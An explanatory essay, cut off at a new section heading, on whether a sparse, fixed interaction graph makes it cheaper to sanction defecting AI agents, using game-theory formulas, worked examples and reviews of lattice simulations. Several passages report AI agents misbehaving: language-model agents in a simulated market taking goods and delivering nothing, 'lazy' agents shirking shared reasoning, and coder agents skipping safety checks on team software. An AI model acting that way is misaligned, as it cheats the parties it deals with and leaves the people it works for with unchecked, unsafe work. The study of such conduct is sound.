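# Does a fixed, sparse interaction graph make it cheaper to sanction defecting AI agents?

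## Defection, sanctions, graphs and the costs to be counted

A multi-agent system is a set of AI programs, today mostly built on large language models, that trade with one another or divide up a job. An agent can often gain by taking what the others provide and giving nothing back, which game theorists call defection. A sanction is a loss that somebody imposes on a defector in response, and imposing it usually costs something too. The interaction graph specifies which agents may deal with each other. A well-known result in evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population, is that cooperation can survive when each agent deals only with a few fixed neighbours, in conditions where it would die out if any agent could meet any other. The question is whether the same restriction would also make it cheaper to sanction defecting AI agents.

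*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a market of eighteen agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can produce one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 for every unit it consumes of the other two, so it has to trade. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Each agent is instructed to care only about its own total and can trade only with seven to nine fixed neighbours. In one version of the market, agents can also pay 1 to inflict a loss of 3 on any other agent. The question for this section is whether the same spending on punishment would deter more defection if each agent had only three neighbours.

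An agent can defect by neglecting shared work as well as by stealing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents" in groups of language models that reason together, and traces the laziness to the structure of the training loss. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), one manager agent and eight coder agents built software together, and agents in the team were less likely than a lone agent to check whether the whole system was safe. Those agents shared a goal and had no reason to cheat, so they are not strictly defectors, but the shared work suffers in much the same way.

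### Two games

Most of the theory rests on two simple games. In the donation game, each of two players decides whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a larger benefit b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* gives the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

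An agent gets c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does, but two cooperators each get b − c while two defectors get nothing. In Ng and Shen's market, a unit of goods costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to the agent that receives it, so roughly b = 3 and c = 1.

The public goods game does the same for a group. Each of G players puts 1 into a pot or puts in nothing, a factor r multiplies the pot, and all G players share the result equally, contributors or not. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, write the payoff of a cooperator with N cooperating partners as r(N + 1)/G − 1, and that of a defector as rN/G. With five players and r = 3:

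| Cooperators among the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Defect | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In every column, the defector earns 1 − r/G (here 0.4) more than a contributor. Checking a jointly built program is a game of this kind, since one agent does the checking and the whole team benefits. In the donation game, a player can sanction one particular partner by refusing to help it, whereas a player that withholds its contribution from a common pot hurts everyone in the group.

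### Fines and who pays for them

F is the fine, the loss that one sanction imposes on the defector, and E is the enforcement cost, the amount the enforcer loses by imposing it. Ng and Shen's agents have F = 3 and E = 1. Other papers use other letters, and many also divide by the number of neighbours. Perc and colleagues use β for the total fine on a defector whose neighbours all punish it, so each punisher imposes β/(G − 1), where G − 1 is the number of neighbours. Anyone comparing figures between papers has to undo that division first.

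Under peer punishment, agents sanction each other and give up some of their own payoff to do so. People do this even when the payoff is real money. In the public goods experiments that Perc and colleagues review, contributions decline from round to round without punishment and rise with it. In some societies players also fine cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment. This can stop fines from deterring anyone, because contributing no longer protects a player from being fined.

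Under institutional punishment, an outside body, such as the platform operator, sanctions defectors and bears the cost. The closest equivalent in the theoretical literature is pool punishment, in which players fund the enforcer themselves. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) points out that peer punishers pay after the game, while contributors to a punishment pool pay in advance. Contributors therefore pay even when nobody defects. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) adds that, with a pool, the fine need not depend on the number of punishers in a group, and the cost of punishing need not depend on the number of defectors. A platform that funds enforcement through compulsory fees is close to a pool that nobody can opt out of.

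The main weakness of peer sanctioning is that agents can opt out of punishing. Suppose that in the group of five, again with r = 3, one agent defects, two contribute but never punish, and two contribute and punish, with F = 0.6 and E = 0.1. Each agent receives 2.4 from the pot. The defector has 1.2 left after two fines. Each punisher has 1.3 after contributing and imposing a fine, while each cooperator that doesn't punish has 1.4. The fines leave the defector with the least, but the punishers still earn less than the cooperators that don't punish.

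An agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free-rider. If agents copy whoever earns more, punishers gradually become free-riders, fines become rare and defection becomes profitable again. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) describes how these "lazy" cooperators crowd out the punishers on which their survival depends. The problem does not correct itself once the defectors have gone, because punishers and free-riders earn the same when there is nobody left to fine.

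The fines needed to deter defection depend on whether agents copy the top earner or work out their own best move. If each fine is halved to 0.3, the defector finishes with 1.8. An agent that works out its own best move would stop defecting, because it would have had 2.0 by contributing. An agent that copies the top earner would start defecting, because 1.8 is still more than anyone else in the group has. In this example, fines must total more than 0.4 to deter a calculating agent and more than 1 to deter a population of copiers.

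Most models of graphs assume that agents' update rule, the rule by which they change strategy, is some form of imitation. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, note that imitation did not emerge in experiments with people. Whether AI agents imitate probably depends on who does the updating. An operator that clones its best-earning configuration is imitating, while a language model that thinks through its next trade is closer to calculating.

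### What a graph does for cooperators

In an interaction graph, nodes are agents and edges join agents that are permitted to deal with each other. An agent's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. In a regular graph every agent has the same degree, such as 2 on a ring or 4 on a square lattice. In a random graph edges are placed at random, so degrees vary around an average. In a scale-free graph a few hubs have very many edges and most agents have few. In a complete graph every agent has an edge to every other. This is the well-mixed population, the standard comparison in the literature. Ng and Shen's market is nearly regular but only moderately sparse, since each agent has seven to nine neighbours, about half of the seventeen possible.

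Clustering is the degree to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and it can vary while k stays the same. For example, each agent has four neighbours on both the square lattice and the kagomé lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, but Perc and colleagues give a clustering coefficient of zero for the square lattice and 1/3 for the kagomé lattice.

This line of research began with network reciprocity, the effect in which cooperators on a graph end up mostly next to other cooperators and so receive most of the benefits that cooperators provide. The sketch below shows nine cooperators (C) on a square lattice, surrounded by defectors (D). Each agent plays the donation game with the agents above, below, left and right of it.

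```
D  D  D  D  D
D  C  C  C  D
D  C  C  C  D
D  C  C  C  D
D  D  D  D  D
```

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, give a cooperator with k neighbours, i of them cooperators, the payoff bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours the payoff bj. Here b is the benefit a cooperator provides to each neighbour and c is the cost of providing it. Suppose b = 5, c = 1, and a three-by-three block of cooperators is surrounded by defectors on a square grid where everyone has four neighbours. The cooperator in the middle earns 16, those halfway along a side earn 11, and those at the corners earn 6. A defector next to the block has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 5, and the defectors further out earn nothing. Every cooperator therefore earns more than every defector without any fines. This could not happen in a well-mixed population,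 because defectors would meet cooperators as often as cooperators do and would avoid the cost of cooperating.

A block of cooperators is most vulnerable at its border. With b = 3, the corner cooperators earn 2 and the defectors next to them earn 3, so defection starts to spread into the block from its corners. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, in general, selection favors cooperation when b/c exceeds k, though this holds only for some update rules.

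The same sorting can also separate cooperators who punish defectors from those who don't. Helbing and colleagues report that with a fixed, limited neighbourhood, punishing cooperators can form their own clusters and so avoid competing directly with cooperators who benefit from the punishment without contributing to it. If that carries over to AI agents, a sparse graph would reduce free-riding on punishment as well as defection.

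### Fixed partners also meet again

A fixed graph has a second effect, which is easy to mistake for network reciprocity. Agents that can deal with only a few others will deal with the same ones repeatedly, so each can base its help on how the other behaved last time. This is direct reciprocity, which requires only repeated interaction, with or without a graph.

*Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) models direct reciprocity with two strategies. A reciprocator helps until its partner defects, then refuses. A defector never helps. If w is the probability of another round, two reciprocators can expect (b − c)/(1 − w) each, while a defector that meets a reciprocator gets b once and then nothing. Reciprocating is therefore the better choice against a reciprocator when w exceeds c/b, which is one in three with the marketplace's figures.

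Refusal is thus already a sanction. The defector loses b in every round that would have followed, and the reciprocator saves c each time, so E is negative in our notation. Second-order free-riding does not arise, because a selfish agent would refuse anyway. However, *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* argues that cooperators who withdraw lose the benefits of cooperation along with the exploitation, whereas a targeted fine lets them keep the benefits. If an agent with three permitted partners cuts one off, perhaps by mistake, it gives up a third of its possible trade, and on a fixed graph it cannot find a replacement.

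Ohtsuki and Nowak also put both effects into one model and calculated how large b/c must be before a single reciprocator is more likely to take over a large population of defectors than pure chance would make it. Their results for an update rule in which neighbours compete, in proportion to their payoffs, to fill a vacated place are these:

| Probability of another round (w) | k = 3 | k = 10 | Well-mixed |
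|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.33 |

Where agents rarely meet twice, the sparse graph cuts the threshold to about a tenth of its size. Where they nearly always meet again, it barely lowers the threshold, from 1.33 to 1.12. AI agents that trade for hundreds of rounds, as Ng and Shen's do, are probably nearer the bottom row. However, w and k are not independent outside the model. An agent that makes one deal a round with a random permitted partner meets each partner every third round on average if it has three partners, but only every seventeenth if it has seventeen. A sparse graph may therefore help mostly by making repeat encounters more frequent, and an experiment that only compares a sparse graph with a complete one cannot separate this effect from the effect of cooperators forming clusters.

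### Dealing, observing and sanctioning

In the models of Perc and colleagues and of Helbing and colleagues, one graph determines which agents share a group with a defector, and those same agents detect and fine it. The operator of a software platform can instead decide separately who deals with whom, who observes whom and who may sanction whom. These choices define a dealing graph, an observation graph and a sanction graph.

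Ng and Shen's market combines a sparse dealing graph with a complete sanction graph. Agents trade and exchange private messages only with their neighbours, but public broadcasts reach every agent, and any agent may sanction any other. The market is therefore poor evidence, in either direction, about what happens when only neighbours may punish.

The software team of Srinivasan and colleagues is arranged differently. The manager has an edge to each of the eight coders, who have no edges among themselves, but all nine share a workspace and can run what is in it. Checking still lapsed, even though every agent could see the others' work, because an edge on the observation graph lets an agent look without giving it a reason to. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, most reliably when the manager also wrote a safety specification. This concentrates responsibility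 in one node and changes who may correct whom, but leaves the interaction graph unchanged.

Research with people has mostly left the last two graphs complete. Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2012), in *Network architecture, cooperation and punishment in public good experiments*, observe that in nearly all such experiments every subject can monitor and punish every other, and they test incomplete networks instead. Theorists sometimes add another graph, which links each agent to those whose strategies can replace its own. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) covers the case where these are different from the agents it plays with. If an operator copies successful configurations across a whole platform, this replacement graph is complete even when the trading graph is sparse, and the sheltered block in the sketch above may not survive.

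### Five meanings of "cheaper"

A claim that a sparse graph makes sanctions cheaper can mean any of five things.

1. The fine needed is smaller: a lower F is enough to make defection a losing strategy.
2. The outlay per enforcer is smaller. This is E times the number of fines that one enforcer imposes.
3. The total outlay is smaller, adding up all enforcers over the whole time until defection is rare.
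4. Net welfare is higher: all agents' payoffs together, after subtracting both the fines and the cost of imposing them.
5. Monitoring costs less, and agents lose less trade, whether because the graph forbids a worthwhile deal or because a partner refuses it.

Cooperation itself is not on the list, because a system can raise it and still lose more than it gains. In one treatment of *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, fines on second-order free-riders significantly raised cooperation but significantly lowered efficiency. Welfare was also lower with sanctions in Ng and Shen's market, where the average honest agent accumulated 685 over 200 rounds with sanctions available and 1,209 with communication alone, in a single run of each. Ng and Shen attribute the gap to agents free-riding on others' sanctions. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since agents that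 all declined to punish should have done about as well as agents that could not. The gap also appeared in the first fifty rounds, before they had added any programmed defectors.

Sparse networks can do better by this measure simply because fewer people can punish. Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori, in *Monitoring and punishment networks in an experimental common pool resource dilemma*, compared a complete network with two kinds of circle. Subjects punished free-riders in all three, but they punished more in the complete network because they had more capacity to do so, and both circles were more efficient.

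Ohtsuki and Nowak roughly estimate how having many partners might make monitoring harder. They assume that the chance of a mistaken move rises with the number of partners, reaching one in four at ten partners. Under the same update rule as in the table, and with endless repetition, reciprocators then need a b/c of 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. This assumes limited memory, which suits people better than software. In Ng and Shen's program, each agent gets a running record of every partner, so the amount of text it has to read grows with the number of partners.

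These measures can easily conflict. Suppose four agents fund a shared service. Each should pay in 6 credits a round. The platform doubles the pot and splits it four ways, so an agent gets back 3 of its own 6 credits and gains 3 by withholding. One agent withholds, and will stop after the first round in which its fines exceed that gain. Each sanction costs the agent that imposes it a flat 0.5 credits, for checking the record and filing a complaint.

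| | All three others may fine | Only two ring neighbours may fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fine needed from each | just over 1 | just over 1.5 |
| Total outlay until the defector stops | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total outlay if fines cannot exceed 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 every round, without end |

On the ring, a defector receives two fines instead of three, so each fine must be 50% larger to deter it, but the total cost of imposing them falls by a third. If fines are capped at 1.2, the saving disappears, because the two neighbours can no longer deter the defector and keep paying for fines that don't work. An operator that imposed one fine of just over 3 at the same flat cost would spend 0.5, with or without the ring.

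This example changed only the sanction graph, and all four agents still shared one pot. If they instead played the donation game in pairs, and the ring limited who played together as well as who could fine whom, the defector would save c with each of two partners rather than three and face two fines rather than three. Each fine would therefore need to be just over c on either graph.

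## Formulas for the fine needed on a regular graph

The agents in the last example work out their own best move. For agents that copy successful neighbours instead, a fine below c may be enough, and on a sparse enough graph they need no fine at all. Evolutionary game theorists have derived formulas for both cases. With some extra arithmetic, the formulas can also be used to separate the saving due to network reciprocity from the saving due to having fewer interactions to police.

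### Why b/c must exceed k

The condition b/c > k that Ohtsuki and colleagues found holds for "death-birth" updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets this rule as social learning, in which a random agent gives up its strategy and copies one of its neighbours, preferring more successful ones. The condition can therefore apply to software agents that don't die.

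An agent's fitness is 1 − s + sP, where P is its total payoff from all its neighbours and s is the strength of selection. The condition holds under weak selection, where s is close to zero, so copying is mostly random and payoffs affect it only slightly. Here, "selection favours cooperation" means that a lone cooperator among N − 1 defectors has more than a 1/N chance of eventually converting them all. If payoffs made no difference, its chance would be exactly 1/N.

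On a ring, a lone cooperator's successors always form one unbroken block, so the condition can be calculated exactly as b/c > 2. On other graphs, the block breaks into pieces and there are too many possible arrangements to handle. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns.

1. Let p be the share of agents that cooperate. Under weak selection p changes very slowly, while neighbourhoods rearrange themselves quickly. One can therefore hold p constant while working out who ends up next to whom.
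2. Copying makes neighbours alike. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, in *Evolutionary graph theory*, explain that an agent and its neighbour share a common ancestor with probability 1/(k − 1), and otherwise the neighbour is like a random member of the population. A cooperator's neighbour therefore cooperates with probability p + (1 − p)/(k − 1), and a defector's neighbour with probability p − p/(k − 1). The difference between the two is 1/(k − 1).
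3. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, so on average the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has.
4. That extra neighbour is worth b to the cooperator, which pays c for each of its k neighbours. The cooperator is ahead by b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

Suppose half the agents on a graph with k = 4 cooperate, with b = 3 and c = 1, and a cooperator and a defector compete to replace an agent that died. Of their three other neighbours, the cooperator has two that cooperate and the defector has one. The cooperator gets 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2 and the defector gets 3, leaving out what they received from the dead agent because it was the same for both. The defector is ahead by 1, so defection spreads if there is no fine.

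Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule b/c > k in simulations of populations of 100 and 500 agents, with a million runs for each setting. The rule fitted the results well, especially in the larger population, but it was a necessary condition and not quite a sufficient one. The fit was somewhat worse on scale-free networks.

### Adding a fine

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, add an outside institution that fines a defector F for each interaction. In the example just given, the defector has four neighbours and so pays 4F. It was ahead by 1, so cooperation spreads once F exceeds 0.25. For any k, the condition under death-birth updating is

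F > c − b/k.

The graph lowers the required fine by b/k. Here F is the fine for one interaction, so a defector's fines total kF per round. With the same b and c, that total must exceed 1 at k = 4, 7 at k = 10 and 97 at k = 100.

A quick way to check this condition is to add F to every payoff. On a regular graph every agent has the same number of interactions, so this changes no comparison between agents. It cancels the defector's fine and reduces the cooperator's cost to c − F. Fining defectors is therefore equivalent to reducing the cost of cooperation by F, and replacing c with c − F in b/c > k gives the condition above. Substituting the fined payoffs into Ohtsuki and colleagues' conditions for any two-strategy game gives the same result, and also confirms Wang and colleagues' thresholds for two other update rules.

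### Where the discount disappears

Wang and colleagues compare four update rules. Under imitation, a random agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, in proportion to fitness, so its own success counts too. Under birth-death updating, the whole population competes to reproduce, and the winner's offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under pairwise comparison, a random agent compares itself with one random neighbour and is more likely to switch the better that neighbour is doing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the smallest fines that work are:

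| Update rule | Fine must exceed | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | c − b/k | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Imitation | c − b/(k + 2) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Birth-death | c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reduction in the required fine depends on how far apart the two competitors are. Under death-birth updating, they are on either side of an empty site, and normally neither helps the other. Under birth-death updating, the contest that matters is between an adjacent cooperator and defector. At k = 4, with half the agents cooperating, the cooperator again has two cooperators among its three other neighbours and the defector has one. But the defector's fourth neighbour is the cooperator it is competing with, so both have two cooperating neighbours and receive 6. The cooperator still pays 4, so the fine has to offset the full amount.

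Pairwise comparison also makes neighbours compete directly, so the result is the same. Ohtsuki and Nowak explain this in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* with two effects, assortativeness (what a strategy earns from others using the same strategy) and spite (what it does to its rivals' payoffs). Under birth-death updating the two effects have equal weight, and the help a cooperator gives its rival exactly cancels its gain from other cooperators. Under death-birth updating assortativeness has more weight. Imitation falls in between, because the agent that may switch strategy is also a competitor and is next to all the others.

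The discount depends on whether the model uses birth-death or death-birth updating. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, point out that the two processes differ only in the order of a birth and a death, and that real populations follow neither order strictly. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that without incentives, birth-death updating never favours cooperation, wherever the cooperators start. Anyone who claims the discount for a population of AI agents therefore has to say how deployed agents change their behaviour, which the formulas can't settle.

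Even under death-birth updating, the discount depends on agents copying the same neighbours they deal with. When the two graphs differ, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that cooperation needs b/c > hg/l, where h is the number of partners an agent deals with, g the number it can copy, and l the number in both groups. With a fine F, the condition becomes F > c − bl/(hg). Suppose each agent on a very large platform trades with four others but can copy any of a hundred, including those four. Then hg/l is 100, and the fine has to exceed 0.97 instead of 0.25. If an agent never copies its trading partners, the discount is zero, because copying, not trading, makes neighbours resemble each other.

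A fine between c − b/k and c also leaves defection profitable for each agent. At k = 4 and F = 0.5, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting saves 1 and pays 0.5 in every interaction. A population of agents that copy others would still move towards cooperation, but an agent that calculated its own payoff would defect.

### The cheapest fine

A fine just above the threshold usually costs more in total than some larger fine, because cooperation spreads extremely slowly and the institution has to keep fining. Wang and colleagues look for the fine that minimises the total cost of moving a population from an initial share of cooperators, p₀, to a target share, T. They find that it is constant over time and exactly twice the threshold. Under death-birth updating it is 2(c − b/k), or 0.5, 1.4 and 1.94 in the three cases above.

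The factor of two comes from how Wang and colleagues measure cost. At any moment the institution imposes fines worth kF on each defector, and the cost at that moment is half the square of the total fines, so doubling the total quadruples the cost. Cooperation spreads at a speed proportional to F minus the threshold. The total cost is therefore proportional to F² divided by that difference, and it is smallest when F is twice the threshold.

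With the best fine F*, the cumulative cost J under death-birth updating is

J = (kNF*)² / 2R × [p₀ − T + ln(T/p₀)], where R = s(k − 2)(ck − b)/(k − 1).

R is the rate at which cooperation spreads. The bracket depends only on the starting and target levels of cooperation, and is 0.19 for a move from 50% to 99%. The corresponding bracket for rewards of the same size to cooperators is 3.42, so fines cost about an eighteenth as much over that range. Fines cost less because there are fewer defectors to fine as cooperation spreads, but more cooperators to reward.

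Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 100 agents, b = 2, c = 1 and k = 4. The optimal fine had the lowest cumulative cost of those they tried, although it was not the fastest, and the result also held on random, small-world and scale-free networks. They note that a constant fine means the institution does not have to track how many agents cooperate, but it still has to detect each defection, which is probably the larger part of monitoring. They also suggest that the optimal fine under death-birth updating leaves the social dilemma in place, with defection still the better move for an individual. By their formula, this is true only if k is below 2b/c. At k = 10 in the example, the optimal fine is 1.4, which makes cooperation the better move for everyone.

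### Two savings, only one of them from reciprocity

The cumulative cost falls steeply as k falls, mostly because agents with fewer neighbours have fewer interactions to police. To isolate the effect of network reciprocity, one can compare two update rules on the same graph. Birth-death updating is a good baseline because the graph does not lower the incentive needed under that rule. Wang, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*, also find that the incentive must exceed c in an infinitely large well-mixed population, just as it must under pairwise comparison on a regular graph.

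Putting F* and R into the cost formula and simplifying gives

J = (2N²/s) × k(k − 1)/(k − 2) × (c − b/k) × [p₀ − T + ln(T/p₀)].

The formula for birth-death updating is the same, except that c replaces c − b/k. Dividing the first cost by this one gives 1 − b/(ck). This ratio does not appear in Wang and colleagues' paper, but it follows directly from their formulas. The table gives both costs, again for b = 3 and c = 1, without the factors that don't depend on k.

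| | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death cost | 6.0 | 11.3 | 101.0 |
| Death-birth cost | 1.5 | 7.9 | 98.0 |
| Death-birth as a share of birth-death | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Under death-birth updating, going from a hundred neighbours to four cuts the cost of sanctioning by a factor of about 65. A factor of about 17 also appears under birth-death updating, so that part of the reduction does not come from cooperators protecting each other. This protection, called network reciprocity, accounts for the remaining factor of about 4. It lowers the cost by 30% at ten neighbours and by only 3% at a hundred.

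Imitation updating gives a smaller saving, with costs of 0.52, 0.76 and 0.97 times the birth-death cost. Pairwise comparison has the same threshold as birth-death updating but costs twice as much, because the population changes half as fast in this model. Using it as the baseline would make the graph look twice as useful only because of this difference in speed.

### If cost is proportional to spending

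Few operators have enforcement bills that grow with the square of what they spend. A platform that pays a fixed amount per complaint, or per credit confiscated, has a bill that grows in proportion. Wang and colleagues' equations for the spread of cooperation can be combined with a proportional cost, and the picture changes a good deal. Here is the total for a fine of F = 2, again leaving out the factors that don't depend on k:

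| | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death cost | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.02 |
| Death-birth cost | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.96 |

The factor-of-17 difference disappears, and the sparse graph now costs about 50% more than the dense one under birth-death updating and only 13% less under death-birth updating. At F = 3, the sparse graph costs more under death-birth updating too, with a cost of 1.64 at k = 4 compared with 1.49 at k = 100.

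There are two reasons for this. An agent with four neighbours incurs fewer fines per round than one with a hundred, but the payoff difference that drives copying shrinks in the same proportion, so the institution has to keep fining for longer. Sparse graphs also sort agents into groups, which leaves fewer pairs of one cooperator and one defector, the only pairs in which copying can change anything. At k = 4, the share of such pairs is two thirds of what it would be by chance.

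The first reason applies only if agents compare total payoffs. If they compared their average payoff per deal, fewer deals wouldn't slow them down, and the reduction in fines would be a real saving again. So I am fairly confident that a sparse graph lowers the threshold fine for copiers of the right kind, but whether it lowers the total bill depends on what enforcement costs and which payoffs agents compare.

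### Finite well-mixed populations

The formulas so far assume a population much larger than k. Most multi-agent systems are small, and Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, work out the fine for a well-mixed population of any size N under pairwise comparison. They average payoffs over partners, so their fine is comparable with F. If there are i cooperators, a defector can meet all i of them while a cooperator can meet only the other i − 1. This gives defectors a further advantage of b/(N − 1), and the fine has to exceed

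c + b/(N − 1).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the fine needed in a well-mixed population is 1.18 for eighteen agents, the size of Ng and Shen's market, and 1.03 for a hundred. A regular graph doesn't lower this fine under birth-death updating. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* covers graphs on which every agent's edges have the same total weight, including regular graphs, and finds that the condition for cooperation on them is the same as in a well-mixed population of the same size. Replacing c with c − F in that condition gives c + b/(N − 1) again.

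A fine above the threshold only makes cooperation more common than defection. Duong and Han also calculate the fine needed to keep a population cooperative for a given share x of the time when agents occasionally change strategy at random. This adds ln(x/(1 − x)) / ((N − 1)β) to the fine, where β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. For a hundred agents and a target of 90%, the required fine is 1.05 when β = 1, 1.25 when β = 0.1 and 3.25 when β = 0.01. Duong and Han write that the fine rises with β for targets above one half, but in their formula it falls. Agents that respond weakly to payoffs therefore need larger fines, and in this example the increase can easily exceed the whole reduction from a sparse graph.

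Duong and Han count cost in proportion to spending. When β is close to zero, the expected total is proportional to the fine, so the cheapest choice is the smallest fine that meets the target. When β is very large, a fine slightly above c + b/(N − 1) costs about half as much in total as one exactly at it, because the population no longer drifts back and forth. For a hundred agents with b = 3 and c = 1, the total is about 27,000 instead of 53,000. Raising the fine further only increases the total, since agents already copy the better strategy every time. The advantage of large fines in the proportional-cost calculation above therefore lasts only while payoffs have a slight influence on copying.

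*Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) analyses schemes, mainly using rewards, in which an institution tries to limit its spending by acting only when cooperation is scarce. The paper's formula implies that, to reach the same long-run level of cooperation, an institution that acts only while at most 50 of 100 agents cooperate needs an incentive about twice as large as one that always acts.

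### What the formulas leave out

Weak selection is the most restrictive assumption. An operator that replaces all its configurations with last week's best earner selects very strongly, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results hold under strong selection. Pair approximation also assumes the graph has no loops, whereas an agent's trading partners often trade with each other. Exact methods now exist for arbitrary graphs. When agents have different numbers of neighbours, adding F to every payoff does not affect them all equally, so the shortcut used above to check the threshold also fails.

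The formulas cover only the donation game, where an agent gains the same amount by defecting whatever the others do. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) extends the cost analysis to games where that gain depends on how many others cooperate, but only for well-mixed populations.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the institution fines every defector and no cooperators. If it instead catches 90% of defections and wrongly fines 10% of cooperative acts, a defector expects to lose only 0.8F more than a cooperator, so the threshold at k = 4 rises from 0.25 to 0.31. The larger problem is that the institution's costs no longer fall to zero as defectors disappear, because it keeps fining cooperators for as long as it operates. On any graph, those fines could soon cost it more than eliminating the defectors did.

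Someone outside the population pays for the fines, so second-order free-riding can't arise. Wang and colleagues set the institution's outlay equal to the fine, whereas in Ng and Shen's market an agent pays 1 to inflict a loss of 3. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) includes this efficiency, the loss inflicted per unit spent, as a separate parameter. A more efficient institution pays less on every graph, but the ratio 1 − b/(ck) stays the same.

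The cheapest incentive may also not be the best one for net welfare. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) finds a significant gap between the two.

Lost trade is probably the largest omission from the formulas for a sparse graph. Once everyone cooperates, an agent with k neighbours earns k(b − c) a round, which in the example is 20 with ten neighbours and 8 with four. Cutting the number of neighbours from ten to four reduces the fine needed to move the population from defection to cooperation from just over 7 per defector per round to just over 1. It also lowers each agent's earnings by 12 a round if the forbidden deals were as valuable as the permitted ones. The institution needs the fines only until defection is rare, but the agents lose the trade for as long as the restriction lasts. There is no loss if each agent has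 a fixed amount of business and can do all of it as easily with four partners as with ten.

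## Simulations of punishment on lattices

In the formulas, an outside institution pays for every fine and payoffs affect copying only slightly. In most of the simulations below, agents pay for their own sanctions and usually copy neighbours that earn more. Punishers can therefore lose out to second-order free-riders, so the first question is whether punishers can survive on a lattice.

### Punishers, free-riders and defectors

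*Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) simulates a public goods game with four strategies. Cooperators contribute but don't punish, and defectors do neither. "Moralists" contribute and fine defectors, while "immoralists" defect and fine other defectors. Each strategy starts with a quarter of the agents, placed at random on a square lattice whose edges wrap around. Each agent belongs to five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours, and adds up its payoffs from all of them. An agent then copies a neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff relative to its own.

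In a well-mixed population the defectors win, once the free-riders have displaced the moralists.

The order of events was different on the lattice. In one run with 10,000 agents and r = 4.4, defectors were ahead after 10 rounds. By round 100, the immoralists had almost died out and cooperators were the most common type. By round 500, cooperators and moralists had formed separate clusters, with defectors in between. Each type then competed with the defectors along its own borders, and the moralists did better. The cooperators, who were the second-order free-riders, lost ground to the defectors rather than to the moralists, and the moralists then took over that ground. By round 2,000, the cooperators were gone and a few defectors survived among a large majority of moralists.

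This works only while defectors remain. If fines are high relative to their cost, the defectors disappear first, and the remaining clusters of cooperators and moralists then grow or shrink by chance. The moralists eventually win because they are already in the majority, but some of these runs needed up to 10 million rounds on a lattice of 160,000 agents. If AI agents revised their strategies once an hour, 2,000 rounds would take about twelve weeks and 10 million rounds more than 1,100 years. Sanctions cost the moralists nothing during that wait, but the remaining cooperators, who don't punish, are a weak point if defectors return. Helbing and colleagues found that a low rate of random strategy changes shortens the wait considerably, because it keeps producing a few defectors.

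Population size also matters, because a strategy can die out by chance on a small lattice. Helbing and colleagues used at least 10,000 agents for this reason. In *When Costly Punishment Becomes Evolutionarily Beneficial*, Ezeigbo (2020) simulated lattices of 25 and 64 agents, and punishers never took over. With 25 agents, defectors took over in 93 of 100 games with punishers and 97 of 100 without. Ezeigbo's game also has different payoffs, so the small lattices may not be why punishers never took over. Still, a market of eighteen agents is much closer in size to Ezeigbo's lattices than to Helbing and colleagues'.

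### What happens at a border

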